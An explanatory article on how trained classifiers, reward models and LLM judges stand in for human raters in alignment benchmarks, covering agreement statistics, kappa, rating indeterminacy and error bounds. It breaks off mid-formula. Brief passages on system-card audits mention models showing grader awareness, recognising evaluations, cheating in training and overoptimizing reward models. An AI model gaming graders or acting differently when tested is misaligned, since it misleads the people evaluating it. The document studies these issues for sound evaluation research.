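# Learned Models of Human Judgment as Ground Truth in Alignment Benchmarks

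## How a model of human judgment comes to score other models

An alignment benchmark is a standard test of whether an AI system, called the *evaluated system*, behaves as people want, such as by giving helpful answers, refusing dangerous requests, and not lying or insulting anyone. No short program can tell an insulting reply from a blunt one, but people can, so such a benchmark needs a *human standard*, which is the judgment of human raters under stated instructions, such as a majority verdict or an average rating. Because raters are slow and cost money, many benchmarks now replace them with a *learned proxy*, a trained model whose score is used in place of theirs. It is hard to know when the proxy's score is an acceptable substitute for the human one.

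In one example from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked two language models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, what happens to the money supply when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, buys bonds. They then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B produced a loop of phrases about increasing the money supply, while Vicuna-13B produced three readable paragraphs on interest rates, inflation and employment. The researchers gave both conversations to GPT-4, a stronger model, and instructed it to decide which assistant had answered better. It chose Vicuna, describing its response as "relevant and accurate".

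Suppose that five people vote on the pair GPT-4 actually judged, and four choose Vicuna. The proxy and the majority agree, so Vicuna gets the point either way. But in Vicuna's first example, mortgage rates may rise when the Federal Reserve buys bonds. This is wrong, because such purchases push bond prices up and interest rates down. A rater who knows some economics would still prefer Vicuna's answer to LLaMA's loop, but would say that Vicuna's answer is inaccurate. GPT-4's output therefore matches the human standard on which answer is better, but not on whether Vicuna's answer is accurate. Whether a proxy is right depends on the question being asked and whose answer is used as the standard.

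### Three kinds of proxy

To build a *toxicity classifier*, developers ask several raters a question about each of many comments, such as whether it is rude enough to drive someone out of a discussion. If three in ten raters say yes, the comment gets the label 0.3. The developers then train a network to predict these labels from the text alone. Given a new text, the network estimates the probability that a reader would find it toxic. This probability is a poor measure of severity, because a mild swear word that nearly everyone flags can outscore a veiled threat that half of readers miss. To use the classifier in a benchmark, researchers have the evaluated system write many texts, run the classifier on them, and report the average score or the share of texts that score above a cutoff such as 0.5. Many toxicity benchmarks have used Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, as the classifier.

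A *preference model*, or reward model, learns from choices. Raters see two responses to one prompt and pick the better. The model is usually a language model with an altered last layer, so that it gives each response a single number r instead of more text. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns the difference between two such numbers into the chance that a rater picks response A over response B:

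Pr(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A and B have equal scores, the model gives A a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises that chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible under the model. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. When A leads by 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B.

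The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score changes none of the predicted choices, so a preference score of 3.2 means nothing by itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared preference models of many sizes and shifted each model's scores so that the starting system averaged zero. It also found that models trained on fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. Developers use preference models mostly in training, to adjust a system so that its answers score higher. In evaluation, a preference model can rank answers from different systems or pick the best of several answers from one system.

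A *judge model* is a general language model that is given material to grade and instructions for grading it. Some developers fine-tune the model on human gradings, but many only write a prompt. According to the survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), the prompt may contain the outputs to grade, the criteria, the mode of grading and sometimes a reference answer. The judge returns a score, a ranking or a label, often with an explanation.

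In the simplest mode, a judge model gives one output a score, for example from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it receives two outputs and picks a winner or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues noted drawbacks of both methods. Single scores can miss small differences and are more likely to shift when the judge changes. Pairwise comparison is harder to scale because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems (45 pairs for ten systems, 4,950 for a hundred). Pairwise verdicts can also depend on the order of the answers. When the researchers showed GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers in both orders, it gave consistent results in only 65% of cases, so in their experiments they ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won both times.

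Scoring outputs one at a time and comparing them in pairs can give different results. Li and colleagues note that a judge may give one output a 5 and another a 4, then fail to pick the first in a direct comparison. A judge may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. A benchmark's choice between the two modes can therefore change its ranking even when the judge and the outputs stay the same.

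A rubric narrows the judge's task by spelling out what earns or loses credit, and a reference answer narrows it further. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials under the default prompt, but in only 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution. GPT-4 is now an old model, and today's judges are far better at mathematics. The more lasting finding is that GPT-4 accepted wrong solutions even to some problems it could solve on its own.

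The three kinds of model get their human judgment in different ways, which affects how they can be checked. Developers who train a toxicity classifier or a preference model must first collect human labels on the question it will answer, and they can hold some back to measure its error. A prompted judge needs no such labels. Zheng and colleagues argued that chat models already lean towards human preferences because developers often train them on human feedback. That is a reason to try one as a judge, but it doesn't show how well the judge will do on a new rubric, for which there may be no human grades.

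### Judges in the 2026 system cards

When a laboratory releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a long document of test results, and judge models now produce many of the numbers in it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes an automated audit of about 4,100 sessions for each evaluated system. In each session, an investigator model probes the system in a simulated scenario, such as an attempt at fraud or an ordinary coding job. A separate judge model, Claude Mythos 5, then scores the transcript on several dozen dimensions, such as warmth and cooperation with misuse.

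The judge scores every transcript on nearly all of these dimensions, so even a conversation about personal finance gets a score for harmful sexual content. The averages therefore depend on the mix of scenarios, and Anthropic treats them as useful mainly for comparing models. Elsewhere in the same card, Claude Opus 4.8 receives a description of "grader awareness" and a full training transcript, and answers yes or no. Grader awareness means that a model reasons about how something will grade its work. What the card calls a classifier may also be a prompted language model, such as the one for successful cheating in training, which is again Opus 4.8.

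Later cards use the judge for assessments that ordinary raters could not make. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes one such scale from the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviews each audit transcript, and a judge then scores from 1 to 10 how far the model treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more requires a link between the internal readouts and a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that mark in 43% of transcripts, against 35% for Mythos 5.1. Interpretability researchers' conclusions from the same readouts could conceivably serve as a human standard for this figure, but a crowd of volunteers could not provide one.

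Using a model as the judge is appealing because an audit needs so many scores. Even two dozen dimensions would require close to 100,000 scores per model, and the company repeats the audit for each model in the comparison. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models, took a month to gather around 30,000 votes when Zheng and colleagues launched it, and each vote was a single choice between two chat answers. Speed matters too, since a developer may want a result for every new version of a model in training. AlpacaEval, a public leaderboard, could compare chat models quickly and automatically because a model judged the answers.

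The third attraction is repeatability. Human panels tire and change their members, while a fixed judge with a fixed prompt can grade this year's model and last year's alike. This works only if the judge stays the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within the company's safety policies. OpenAI cautions that policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers should not generally compare the results with those in earlier cards. That caution applies to any grader, human or learned. A score may rise from 90% under one grader to 93% under its successor even if the evaluated system has not changed.

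### Human score, proxy score and the gap between them

Let h and p be the human and proxy scores of one output, on the same scale. For yes/no verdicts, both are 1 or 0. For ratings, h may be the average of several raters' scores, and for pairwise comparisons, a win can count as 1, a tie as one half and a loss as 0. An evaluated system's average scores over its n outputs are H = (h₁ + … + hₙ)/n and P = (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n. A benchmark that uses a proxy publishes P, although its readers want to know H.

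The value of h depends on the raters' instructions. Anthropic reports a harmless response rate of 94.67% for Fable 5.1 on single harmful requests without a system prompt, and says its grading is deliberately conservative. Many of the failed responses discouraged drug use but also contained procedural detail. Raters told to fail responses containing such detail would score these 0, while raters asked the looser question of whether the response was responsible might score many of them 1. A proxy that accurately predicts the first group's scores can therefore be badly wrong about the second group's.

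Three quantities describe how p relates to h. The *agreement rate* is the share of items on which proxy and human standard give the same verdict. *Proxy error* is the average size of the item-by-item difference, that is, the average of |p − h|, and for yes/no verdicts it equals one minus the agreement rate. *Proxy bias* is P − H, the amount by which the proxy flatters a system or, if negative, shortchanges it. Here are ten invented outputs of one system, with 1 for acceptable and 0 for unacceptable:

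| Output | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score h | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | H = 0.6 |
| Proxy score p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | P = 0.7 |
| Difference \|p − h\| | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

The proxy and people agree on seven outputs, so the agreement rate is 70% and the proxy error is 0.3. The proxy bias is only 0.1, because the wrongful fail on output 6 cancels one of the wrongful passes on outputs 7 and 8. If all three mistakes had been wrongful passes, the agreement rate would still be 70%, but P would be 0.9 and the bias 0.3. If all three had been wrongful fails, the bias would be −0.3.

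Preference models' scores have no natural zero, so they need to be adjusted before these definitions can be applied. Gao and colleagues shifted every model's scores to the same zero point and rescaled them before comparing models. Without a similar adjustment, P − H for a preference model is the difference between two scores in arbitrary units.

### When the evaluated system gives the verdicts

In the benchmarks described so far, the evaluated system writes text and the proxy grades it. Other benchmarks test the system's own judgment. The system decides whether each text in a fixed set is acceptable and scores a point whenever its verdict matches the proxy's.

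If the ten outputs in the table are the fixed texts, a system whose verdicts match the human ones on all ten would score 70%, because the key is wrong on three of them. A system that copied the proxy, including its mistakes, would score 100%. A score of 90% can mean different things. If the system departs from the key only on text 7, it corrects one of the proxy's mistakes and agrees with people on eight texts. If it departs only on text 9, it adds a mistake of its own and agrees with people on six.

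The two designs produce different errors. When the proxy grades outputs, it can score a system's writing too high or too low, and errors in opposite directions cancel in the average. If the proxy supplies the answer key instead, a system loses the point on a wrongly keyed text exactly when its yes/no verdict matches the human one.

### Truth by stipulation

All the proxies above are claimed, explicitly or implicitly, to predict what people would say. Some experiments treat a learned model's output as the truth without making that claim. Gao and colleagues studied what happens when a system is optimized hard against an imperfect preference model. Using human judgments as the truth would have required very many labels, so they instead used the output of a preference model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the *gold* model. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained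 smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels.

Their experiment uses both designs above. They held out a tenth of the labelled pairs to test how well each small model predicted the gold model's choices, which is the answer-key design. Then they optimized systems against the small models and had the gold model grade what the systems wrote.

In such an experiment, the gold model's score is correct by definition, so researchers can measure exactly how far a proxy's scores diverge from it. The result applies to human judgment only if proxies diverge from it in much the same way, and they may not. The gold model's labels always favored the higher-scoring response, whereas human raters disagree with one another and with themselves. The gold model also had the same GPT-3 architecture as the proxies, so it may share errors with them that a person would notice.

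Gao and colleagues used KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence to measure how hard they had optimized a system. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the average of the logarithm of each output's new probability divided by its old one, weighted by the new probabilities. If a system answers yes to a yes-or-no question half the time before training and nine times in ten afterward, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

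In best-of-n sampling, a common method, the system writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The resulting KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.19 nats for two answers, 5.9 for a thousand and 10 for sixty thousand, the largest n in the experiment. Reinforcement learning, which changes the system itself step by step, required far more divergence for the same gain in score. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization between methods, although it gave them smooth and predictable curves within one method.

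## What agreement with human raters shows about a proxy

In the gold-model experiments, the gold model's output was correct by definition, so it needed no justification. A proxy for human judgment does need one, and its developers usually offer its rate of agreement with human raters. The best-known figure is 85%, for GPT-4 and human experts in 2023. That number is hard to interpret on its own. It is impressive if people agree with one another on 81% of the same items, but worthless if a proxy that didn't use the text would have reached 90%.

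### Whose verdicts the proxy matches

A proxy can have several correct agreement rates, depending on which raters it is compared with. Suppose three people from one community and two from another rate 100 comments as offensive or not. All five agree on 80 comments and split by community on the other 20. The majority verdict then always matches the larger community's. A proxy that copies the majority verdict agrees with the majority on 100% of comments, with the smaller community on 80%, and with a rater drawn at random from the five on 92%.

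*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) therefore begins by specifying a population of raters, such as all of a system's users in one region, women over 45, or licensed radiologists.

What agreement shows also depends on the question put to the raters. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judge models on several sets of labelled answer pairs. In MT-Bench the labels record which answer human experts preferred, while in JudgeBench they record which answer is objectively correct. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. The judges' MT-Bench scores were close, so small differences could move a judge several places. But Llama's result on JudgeBench was poor by any measure, and its high rank on MT-Bench gave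 no indication of that.

### Items with more than one reasonable verdict

Even a well-defined group of raters may have no single verdict on an item. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* attributes this to ambiguity, where a task gives too little context to tell what a speaker meant, and vagueness, where a task depends on a loosely defined concept such as "stereotype". More careful raters would not fix either problem.

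While collecting votes for MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues showed raters GPT-4's judgment when it differed from their own and asked whether it was reasonable. Raters said yes in 75% of cases, but were willing to change their choice in only 34%. So in about four out of ten disagreements, raters kept their own choice while accepting that GPT-4's was reasonable. Some may have been swayed by a fluent explanation, but an agreement rate counts all these cases as errors by the judge.

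Guerdan and colleagues call this *rating indeterminacy* and attribute much of the problem to how the question is asked. Most rating tasks use *forced choice*, in which the rater must pick one option. The alternative is a *response set*, in which the rater marks every reasonable option. In the invented example below, raters who would accept either label pick "toxic" a quarter of the time when forced to choose.

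| | Accept only "toxic" | Accept only "not toxic" | Accept either | Tick "toxic" under forced choice | Accept "toxic" in a response set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment 1 | 30% | 30% | 40% | 40% | 70% |
| Comment 2 | 40% | 60% | 0% | 40% | 40% |

A majority vote labels both comments "not toxic". A judge that calls the first one toxic loses a point, although 70% of raters would accept its answer. Collecting more forced choices doesn't help, because the two comments would produce the same 40% with a thousand raters as with ten. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if raters never make a mistake, forced choices determine the underlying response sets only when the options cover every combination a rater could find reasonable. Here, adding a "maybe" option for raters who accept both labels would meet that condition.

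Human raters and a model judge must both choose a label for ambiguous items, and they may choose differently. If raters tend to label these items "not toxic" and the judge tends to label them "toxic", the judge's agreement score falls even though neither label is wrong. A second judge that tends to choose "not toxic" scores higher on these items without being any better at identifying toxicity.

Guerdan and colleagues tested whether this could change which judge an evaluator picks by comparing five commercial models on Civil Comments, a public dataset of comments that people have rated for toxicity. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of the raters would accept that label, and measured how often each judge's ratings led to the same decision. Because the dataset contains only forced choices, they had to assume how many raters who ticked "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also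 have accepted "toxic".

With that share at zero, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the best judge, matching the human decision on 61% of comments, while Mistral Small matched it on 6%. With the share at 30%, Sonnet matched on 55% and Mistral Small on 84%. Choosing a judge by ordinary agreement with the majority verdict led to Sonnet both times, because the assumption did not change the forced choices. In the second case, Sonnet was about 34% worse than the best judge available.

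The weak point is the assumed share, because raising it from zero to 5% doubled the proportion of comments that counted as toxic. The researchers argued that 30% was plausible because the judges' own response sets gave shares from 4% to 44%. But these judges are language models, and the share among human raters is still unknown. The later version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, expands the evaluation to 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial models. There, judges selected by forced-choice validation performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

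In the first version, the researchers also ran simulations in which they knew every rater's true response set. A decision based on one rating per item differed from the whole population's decision on 30% of items. Collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than switching to a better agreement measure did. One rating per item with a "maybe" option worked as well as three without it.

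Careless rating did less harm than forced choice. Human slips lower every judge's measured agreement by similar amounts, so the ranking of the judges mostly survives. Forced choice can change the ranking because judges differ in how they answer doubtful cases. Guerdan and colleagues recommend that evaluators who have only old forced-choice data compare the full distribution of human votes with the distribution of the judge's answers over repeated runs. This comparison can distinguish a 51–49 split from a unanimous verdict, but it can't distinguish between the two comments in the table.

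### People as the baseline

If people disagree this much, it seems unfair to demand 100% agreement from a proxy. The usual remedy is to compare it with how well people agree among themselves, and Zheng and colleagues' experiment of 2023 became the model for such comparisons. Six chat models answered the 80 two-turn questions of MT-Bench, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, voted between pairs of answers. The researchers worked out how often GPT-4 gave the same verdict as a randomly chosen person, and how often two randomly chosen people gave the same verdict. For the first turn of each conversation they found:

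| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Random verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties left out | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| Ties counted | 66% | 63% | 33% |

A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose each rater independently gives the group's usual verdict on 90% of items. Two raters then agree on 82% of items (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), while a proxy that always gave the usual verdict would agree with each of them on 90%. To reach 85% agreement, a proxy would have to give the usual verdict on about 94% of items. Under these assumptions, GPT-4 matched the group's usual verdict more often than a typical rater did.

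As with the ten invented outputs earlier, the agreement rate leaves out the direction of the disagreements. If all of GPT-4's favored longer answers, they would pile up in the scores of long-winded systems, and the rate could still be 85%. (How an agreement rate limits the error in a system's score is the subject of the triangle-inequality argument.)

The agreement rate also depends on which systems are in the test. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people 70% of the time when two models were similar in quality and nearly 100% of the time when they were far apart. A developer could therefore raise a judge's agreement rate just by adding weak systems to the validation set. The lower end of that range is more relevant when comparing two strong modern systems.

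Calderon, Reichart and Dror turned the human baseline into a formal decision rule in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). At least three people rate the same sample of items. The evaluator leaves out one of them and asks, item by item, whether the proxy or the missing person comes closer to the remaining raters. If they are equally close, both get credit. Let ρ_f be the share of items on which the proxy gets credit and ρ_h the share on which the person does. The proxy beats that person if a statistical test supports

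ρ_f > ρ_h − ε

where ε is an allowance for the proxy's being cheaper and faster. The evaluator repeats this for every rater, corrects for having run several tests, and lets the proxy replace the raters if it beats at least half of them. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the raters are experts and 0.1 when they are crowd workers, since experts cost more.

Suppose that on 100 items, the proxy and the held-out rater are equally close to the other raters on 80, the proxy is closer on 8, and the held-out rater is closer on 12. Then ρ_f is 0.88 and ρ_h is 0.92. With ε at 0.2, the proxy passes easily. With ε at 0.1, ρ_f is still above the threshold of 0.82, but the margin is too small to be significant at the 5% level with 100 items. It would be significant with 400 items in the same proportions.

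The rule improves on quoting two percentages side by side because it accounts for sample size and requires the evaluator to state how much accuracy to trade for cost. But its standard is relative, so where raters agree poorly, the left-out rater is easy to match. And since the test counts how often the proxy is closer than that rater, regardless of the direction of its errors, a proxy with a consistent slant can pass. In trials with six language models on ten datasets, the models could sometimes replace human annotators, and closed models such as GPT-4o did better than open ones.

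### Agreement by chance

A proxy can often agree with human raters without evaluating the responses. Suppose raters label 90% of a system's responses safe, and a proxy labels responses safe at random 90% of the time. Both labels will be "safe" on 81% of items (0.9 × 0.9) and "unsafe" on 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so the agreement rate is 82%. A proxy that labeled every response safe would have an even higher agreement rate, 90%.

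In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, now called *Cohen's kappa*. If p_o is the observed agreement rate and p_e the rate expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance agreement a proxy achieves. For the random proxy it is (0.82 − 0.82)/0.18, or zero. It is also zero for the proxy that calls everything safe, because that proxy's actual and chance agreement are both 90%. If raters call 100 of 1,000 responses unsafe, and a proxy catches 70 of these and wrongly flags 30 safe ones, it agrees with the raters on 940 responses, or 94%. That is only slightly higher than the agreement of the proxy that calls everything safe, but its kappa is 0.67.

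Kappa can also mislead when unsafe responses are rare, as the failures that safety benchmarks test for often are. Suppose the same proxy still catches seven in ten unsafe responses and flags one in thirty safe ones, but only 10 of the 1,000 responses are unsafe. Agreement rises to 96.4% and kappa falls to 0.27, though the proxy is no better or worse at telling safe from unsafe responses. An evaluator can avoid this problem by separately reporting the share of unsafe responses the proxy catches and the share of safe ones it flags.

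Norman and colleagues measured the gap between raw agreement and kappa using about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges from nine providers. On MT-Bench, kappa was 34 to 41 points below raw agreement for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with raw agreement of 85% and a kappa of 0.51. The researchers conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges discriminate, and they attribute the gap to chance.

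Chance explains only part of the gap between raw agreement and kappa. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, because there are three possible verdicts (A, B or tie), so 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The study's typical kappa is lower, about 0.48, probably because the raw rate leaves out pairs that people called ties, while kappa seems to include them. With ties counted, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to 65% agreement, almost exactly what Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 on the same benchmark. If this explanation is right, about 20 points of the gap come from ties and 17 from chance. On RewardBench, where every pair has a preferred answer, the average gap was only about 10 points.

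The human baseline needs the same correction for chance before it can be compared with a judge's kappa. Two people agreed on 63% of MT-Bench verdicts with ties counted, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.45 if chance agreement is one third. A judge with a kappa of 0.48 is then about as good as a person at predicting another person's vote. A kappa near 0.5 may be close to the most agreement possible on questions of taste, even though it looks low next to 85%.

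### Consistent judges can be consistently wrong

A judge that gives the same verdict every time has what psychologists call *reliability*. Developers sometimes cite this consistency in a judge's defense, but it doesn't establish *validity*, which means measuring the intended thing. A judge that always picked the first of two answers would be perfectly reliable but have no validity.

Norman and colleagues found milder cases among models in actual use. They had each model judge the same comparisons several times and measured its agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but can handle several sets of ratings and graded scales. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Qwen 3 8B had the highest alpha, 0.992. Yet when the researchers presented each pair in both orders, it chose the answer in one position 69% of the time,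 compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an alpha of 0.988 and favored one position about 62% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly less consistent across runs but showed almost no preference for either position.

Even repeatability depends on the settings. Norman and colleagues ran their judges at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. They report that judges repeat over 95% of their verdicts at that setting but as few as 70% at a temperature of 1, citing earlier tests including Haldar and Hockenmaier's *Rating Roulette* (2025).

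A better argument for consistency checks is that human labels are unreliable too. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing judges without any labels. Thirteen models compared six answers to each of 650 questions, two at a time and in both orders, and the study counted how often swapping the order changed which answer the model preferred. In the harder half of the test, where one model had written all six answers, even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were inconsistent on nearly a quarter of pairs. The human rate on complex tasks was higher, at about a third.

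Across the thirteen models, this measure had a correlation of 0.89 with results on RewardBench 2, a test that does use labels. Inconsistency is a useful warning, because a judge that prefers A in one order and B in the other must be wrong at least once, unless the answers are equally good. But a consistent judge can still be inaccurate. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer answer never contradicts itself. Capable models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which would produce the correlation even if some consistent judges were inaccurate.

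Agreement between different judges is also weak evidence of accuracy when the judges share errors. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single judge. Language models learn from much of the same text and often from one another's outputs, so they are likely to share errors. On votes from Chatbot Arena, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude agreed with one another on 94% to 96% of clear verdicts, but with people on only 83% to 87%. Whether safety judges agree any better is covered in the discussion of new systems.

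*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) evaluates GPT-5.4's analyses of 22 free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students compared the analyses with the court's own reasoning and rated each of four steps for thoroughness from 1 to 5, or 0 if the step was missing. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro rated the same analyses under the same instructions.

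The three judge models agreed with one another much more than the students agreed among themselves (alpha of 0.41 against 0.09). But the judges' correlations with the students' average rating were only 0.16 for Claude, 0.24 for DeepSeek and 0.33 for GPT-5.5. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges share their own rating pattern, and that they are reliable but not a valid substitute for people.

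### What noisy human labels can hide

Raina and colleagues warn against taking the students' low alpha of 0.09 at face value. It could mean that the ratings were mostly noise, in which case no judge could have correlated well with them. The students' ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but nearly all of them were fours and fives, so chance alone would have produced much of that agreement. The rare-failure effect from the safety example also appears in this real dataset: on the simpler question of whether a step was present at all, the students disagreed in just 11 of 240 cases, yet chance-corrected agreement was still only 0.14.

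Standard test theory gives a rough idea of how much the noise matters. Suppose each item has a true average rating, the one a very large panel would give, and raters scatter around it independently. If r is the correlation between two single raters across items, the average of k raters has a reliability of

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

and even a proxy that knew the true averages would correlate with the panel's average at no more than the square root of R. Treating the students' alpha as r gives R = 0.23 for three raters, and a ceiling of about 0.48. Seen against that ceiling, GPT-5.5's 0.33 is respectable. It would correspond to a correlation of about 0.69 with the true averages, and Claude's 0.16 to about 0.33. These are loose estimates, since an alpha from so few cases is itself uncertain, but they leave room for anything from a poor judge to a fairly good one.

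More raters per item would help show whether GPT-5.5's measured correlation is limited by rater noise or by real disagreement. The ceiling rises to 0.69 with nine raters and 0.85 with 27. If noise was lowering the correlation, it should climb to about 0.47 and then 0.59. If it stayed near 0.33 as the panel grew, the disagreement would be real. Adding more cases with three raters each would estimate the correlation more precisely but would not raise the ceiling.

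The study also contains some evidence in the judges' favor. GPT-5.4 wrote its analyses under three prompts, and the judges and the students put these in the same order for both thoroughness and concision. For a benchmark that only ranks systems, this may matter more than agreement on single items, because averaging reduces scattered errors. But the support is modest, since two orderings of three prompts would match by chance one time in six.

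Low agreement with human raters sometimes reflects a proxy's own errors more than noise in the human ratings. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had nine people score 300 answers from a small GPT-2 model on a scale from 0 to 100. The correlation between two raters averaged 0.967, so a proxy could in principle reach a correlation of almost 1 with the human ratings. Two judge models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, reached only 0.275 and 0.340, and noise in the human ratings explains little of that gap. Llama gave the same score in all three runs for 97% of answers, but its scores averaged 23 points higher than people's. Both judges are small and far weaker than those used in current system cards, so these results don't show how well a leading model would do.

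A larger panel can also reveal disagreement that an average hides. Suppose ten raters all give one answer 3 out of 5, while five of them give a second answer 1 and the other five give it 5. Both answers average 3. A proxy that scores both answers 3 matches the averages perfectly, even though no rater gave the second answer a 3.

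## The triangle-inequality argument and its premises

Agreement studies compare a proxy with people, and benchmarks compare an evaluated system with the proxy. Neither measures how the system compares with people, which is what readers want to know. The usual argument is that the system is close to the proxy and the proxy is close to people, so the system is close to people.

In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) set out this argument for reward functions, which are rules that score each step an AI agent takes. If the true reward function is hard to consult, a benchmark's builders can consult it once to learn a proxy within a known distance ε of it. Anyone can then measure a new model's distance from the proxy and add ε to get an upper limit on its distance from the true reward function. Gleave and colleagues thought this would suit benchmarks,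 "which can be expensive to build but should be cheap to use".

The argument depends on three premises. The measure of closeness must be a true distance, both distances must be measured on the same items, and their sum must be small compared with the differences the benchmark reports.

### From two distances to a third

Consider a benchmark in which the system judges a fixed set of texts and the proxy supplies the answer key. Let f, p and h be the verdicts of the system, the proxy and the human standard, and let d be the share of texts on which two of them differ. If f and h differ on a text, p can't match both, so it differs from at least one. Every text that counts toward d(f,h) therefore also counts toward d(f,p) or d(p,h), and

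d(f,h) ≤ d(f,p) + d(p,h)

This is the triangle inequality, so called because no side of a triangle is longer than the other two together. It also holds for numerical scores if d is the average absolute difference, because |f − h| is never more than |f − p| + |p − h| for each text.

The same rule gives a lower limit. Since d(f,p) can't exceed d(f,h) + d(p,h), d(f,h) must be at least d(f,p) − d(p,h). Swapping f and h in this reasoning gives the opposite difference, so

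d(f,h) ≥ |d(f,p) − d(p,h)|

Suppose a system differs from the proxy on 10% of texts, and the proxy differs from people on 15%. The system can then differ from people on anywhere from 5% to 25% of texts, so its published accuracy of 90% corresponds to a true accuracy between 75% and 95%.

For yes/no labels there is an exact formula. If the system differs from the proxy on a text and the proxy differs from people, the system must match people, because there are only two labels. The sum d(f,p) + d(p,h) counts such a text twice, although it adds nothing to the system's true error. Subtracting both counts gives

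d(f,h) = d(f,p) + d(p,h) − 2 × Pr(f differs from p and p differs from h)

With 100 texts, 10 departures from the key and 15 errors in the key, everything depends on how many texts are in both groups:

| Departures from the key that fall on its errors | System's true error |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 25% |
| 1.5 of 10 (the average if the two are unrelated) | 22% |
| 5 of 10 | 15% |
| 10 of 10 | 5% |

The published score is 90% in all four cases, even though the system's disagreements with the proxy are all mistakes by the system in the top row and all corrections of the proxy's mistakes in the bottom row. Neither the leaderboard, which involves no people, nor the agreement study, which doesn't involve the system, shows how far these disagreements overlap with the proxy's mistakes. People can find the overlap by labeling only the 10 texts on which the system and the proxy differ.

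With three or more labels, the formula becomes an inequality again, because the system can disagree with an incorrect proxy label and still be wrong. This happens, for example, when people label a text hateful, the proxy labels it spam and the system labels it harmless.

### Measures that are not distances

A measure of distance is a *metric* if it is zero exactly when two things are the same, is equal in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality. Gleave and colleagues use a *pseudometric*, which also allows different things to be at distance zero. That suits preference models, because two models whose scores differ by a constant predict the same choices. The argument works for both kinds of measure, so it covers disagreement rates, average absolute errors and root-mean-square errors.

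Squared error doesn't. If an answer gets 1 from the system, 2 from the proxy and 3 from people, the squared differences are 1, 1 and 4, and 4 is more than 1 + 1. Crammer, Kearns and Wortman (2008), in *Learning from Multiple Sources*, handle such cases with an approximate version of the rule:

e(f,h) ≤ α × (e(f,p) + e(p,h))

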